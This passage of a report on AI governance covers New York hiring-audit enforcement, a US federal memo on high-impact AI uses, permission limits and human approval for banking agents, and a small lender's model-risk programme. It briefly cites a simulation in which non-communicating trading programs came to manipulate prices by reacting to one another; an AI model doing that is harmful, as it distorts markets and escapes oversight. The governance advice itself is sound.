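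The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same documents and found at least 17 possible breaches. One company may account for several of these, so the count doesn't show how many companies broke the law. Since the documents were the same, the difference must come from how each side reviewed them. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

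An organisation can run the same check on itself. The lender's internal auditors could give ten approved validation reports to an outside reviewer. If the reviewer finds eight problems where the lender's own team found one, the team needs better methods or more independence.

The department accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to use interviews and tool demonstrations where appropriate. These could show how much weight an employer gives a score, which a published report may not. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but Wright and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify whether a violation is per system, applicant or job advertisement. At the top rate, an employer would owe $150,000 after 100 days for one violation, or $3 million if each of 20 advertisements counted separately.

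None of this shows whether the law has changed who gets hired. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. To find out, researchers would need hiring results from before and after the law took effect, including results from employers it doesn't cover.

### US federal agencies under M-25-21

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires most US federal agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety.

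Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for these uses. They must test a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must stop it.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report waivers to the budget office and review them regularly. Limited pilots can also be exempt.

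Agencies still have some of the discretion that weakens New York's law. An official could argue that a benefit claimant's fraud score is only one of many items in the file, so it isn't a principal basis for the decision. But the agency must still list the system, so outsiders can dispute the classification, whereas a New York employer that decides its tool isn't covered publishes nothing.

The number of uses an agency has stopped is a poor measure of how strict it is. Suppose an agency lists 200 uses, classes 20 as high-impact, grants two waivers and stops none. The other 18 may all have complied, or staff may have moved doubtful uses to a lower class before the deadline. To find out, an auditor should ask for the reason behind every change of class from one year to the next.

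### Generative and agentic systems

The US bank guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, so American banks have to devise much of their own approach. In the UK survey, firms that completed the full version reported how they limit what agents may do, and each could report more than one kind of limit.

| What the agent may do | Share of firms | How the lender might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | Summarise bank statements for an underwriter |
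| Act within fixed rules | 46% | Ask an applicant for a missing payslip |
| Act, but get approval for certain steps | 22% | Draft a payment plan and send it once an employee agrees |
| Start and carry out actions with little live supervision | 2% | Negotiate payment plans with borrowers |

The last row represents about two firms. Counting plans for the coming year, 34 percent of firms expected to use agents for automated messages to customers, but no more than 9 percent expected to use them to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions by itself.

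Most of these firms control agents mainly by restricting their permissions. This is sensible, because a firm can check a list of permissions much more easily than it can test everything an agent might write. But an agent can still do harm within its permissions. If a software fault makes every file look incomplete, the lender's agent could ask all 10,000 applicants for payslips they have already sent. The lender should also limit how many messages the agent can send in an hour.

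Human approvers may have too little time to review each decision. If a lender's agent drafts 600 payment plans a day and one employee has eight hours to approve them, each plan gets 48 seconds. The lender could let the agent act alone when a plan changes the monthly payment by less than $50 and send the rest to the employee. If that leaves 60 plans a day, each gets eight minutes. Someone else should check a random sample of the smaller changes. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consider overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop. The head of collections should therefore be accountable for all 600 plans, including those that no employee read.

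Testing each agent separately can miss problems that arise between them. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton simulation in which trading programs that did not communicate could still come to manipulate prices by repeatedly reacting to one another. Shared suppliers also link firms. In the UK survey, three companies accounted for 79 percent of reported cloud and computing relationships, so a faulty update from one of them could affect many firms at once.

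The lender's inventory should record which data each agent can read, which actions it can take, the limits on those actions and who can switch it off. A statement summariser that gains permission to send emails should go back for approval, even if its language model has not changed.

### Cost, delay and paper compliance

Jönsson and colleagues warn that adopting a full framework too early can lead to inefficiency and frustration. They advise organisations without any machine learning operations to begin with trial projects, and those at the next level to establish basic data governance, reproducible training and some monitoring. However, an organisation whose trial model already affects real applicants needs a named owner and decision records from the first day.

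Reviews can also prolong the harm they are meant to prevent, by delaying corrections. If a committee meets monthly, a correction waits about two weeks on average. A model that wrongly refuses 400 people a month would wrongly refuse about 200 in that time. The lender should let two committee members approve an urgent correction and have the full committee review it at the next meeting.

Small organisations have less data as well as fewer staff. An employer with 200 applicants a year may need an audit that pools data from several employers. The employer should still compare the pooled applicants with its own and choose its cut-off score carefully, because the same tool can have different effects at different cut-offs.

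Compliance that exists only on paper takes time and money without catching errors. One audit that Gerchick and colleagues read used only test data, yet a dashboard showed every result in green. An auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Before paying for a review, the lender should ask what result would count as a failure and what would happen next.

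### A minimum programme for five models

Suppose a small lender has five models and no model risk department. Its yearly programme might look like this, with illustrative amounts of work:

| Model | Risk | Before use | While in use | Days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model | High | Independent validation, fairness test and explanation test | Monthly checks and a yearly review | 40 |
| Vendor's fraud score | High | Test on old cases; contract with notice of changes | Monthly error checks and a sample of blocked applicants | 15 |
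| Collections score | Medium | Back-test on existing borrowers | Quarterly checks | 12 |
| Language model that summarises bank statements | Medium | Test on 200 statements | Weekly repeat of the test | 12 |
| Forecast of application numbers | Low | Inventory entry | A yearly look at its errors and uses | 1 |

That comes to 80 days. Another 20 days for the inventory, staff training and outside checks would bring the total to 100, or a little under half of one full-time job. The first year will take longer.

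The lender needs an owner for each model and at least one reviewer who did not help build it. Three people can form the committee: a senior executive, the compliance officer and someone who deals with customers. The owner of a model should not vote on it. Once a year, an outside auditor can spend two days rebuilding old decisions, looking for unlisted models and checking that staff acted on alerts.

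In the first month, the lender should list its models, name their owners and make sure the decision log saves inputs, scores and versions, because it can't recreate those records later. In the second month, it should test the credit model and the fraud score, because either can stop someone from getting a loan. In the third month, it should switch off each model for an hour in a test system to see whether the manual fallback works.

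If the lender can spare only 30 days in the first year, it should use them for the inventory, the decision log and a basic validation of the credit model. It should also stop using any model that nobody is willing to own.
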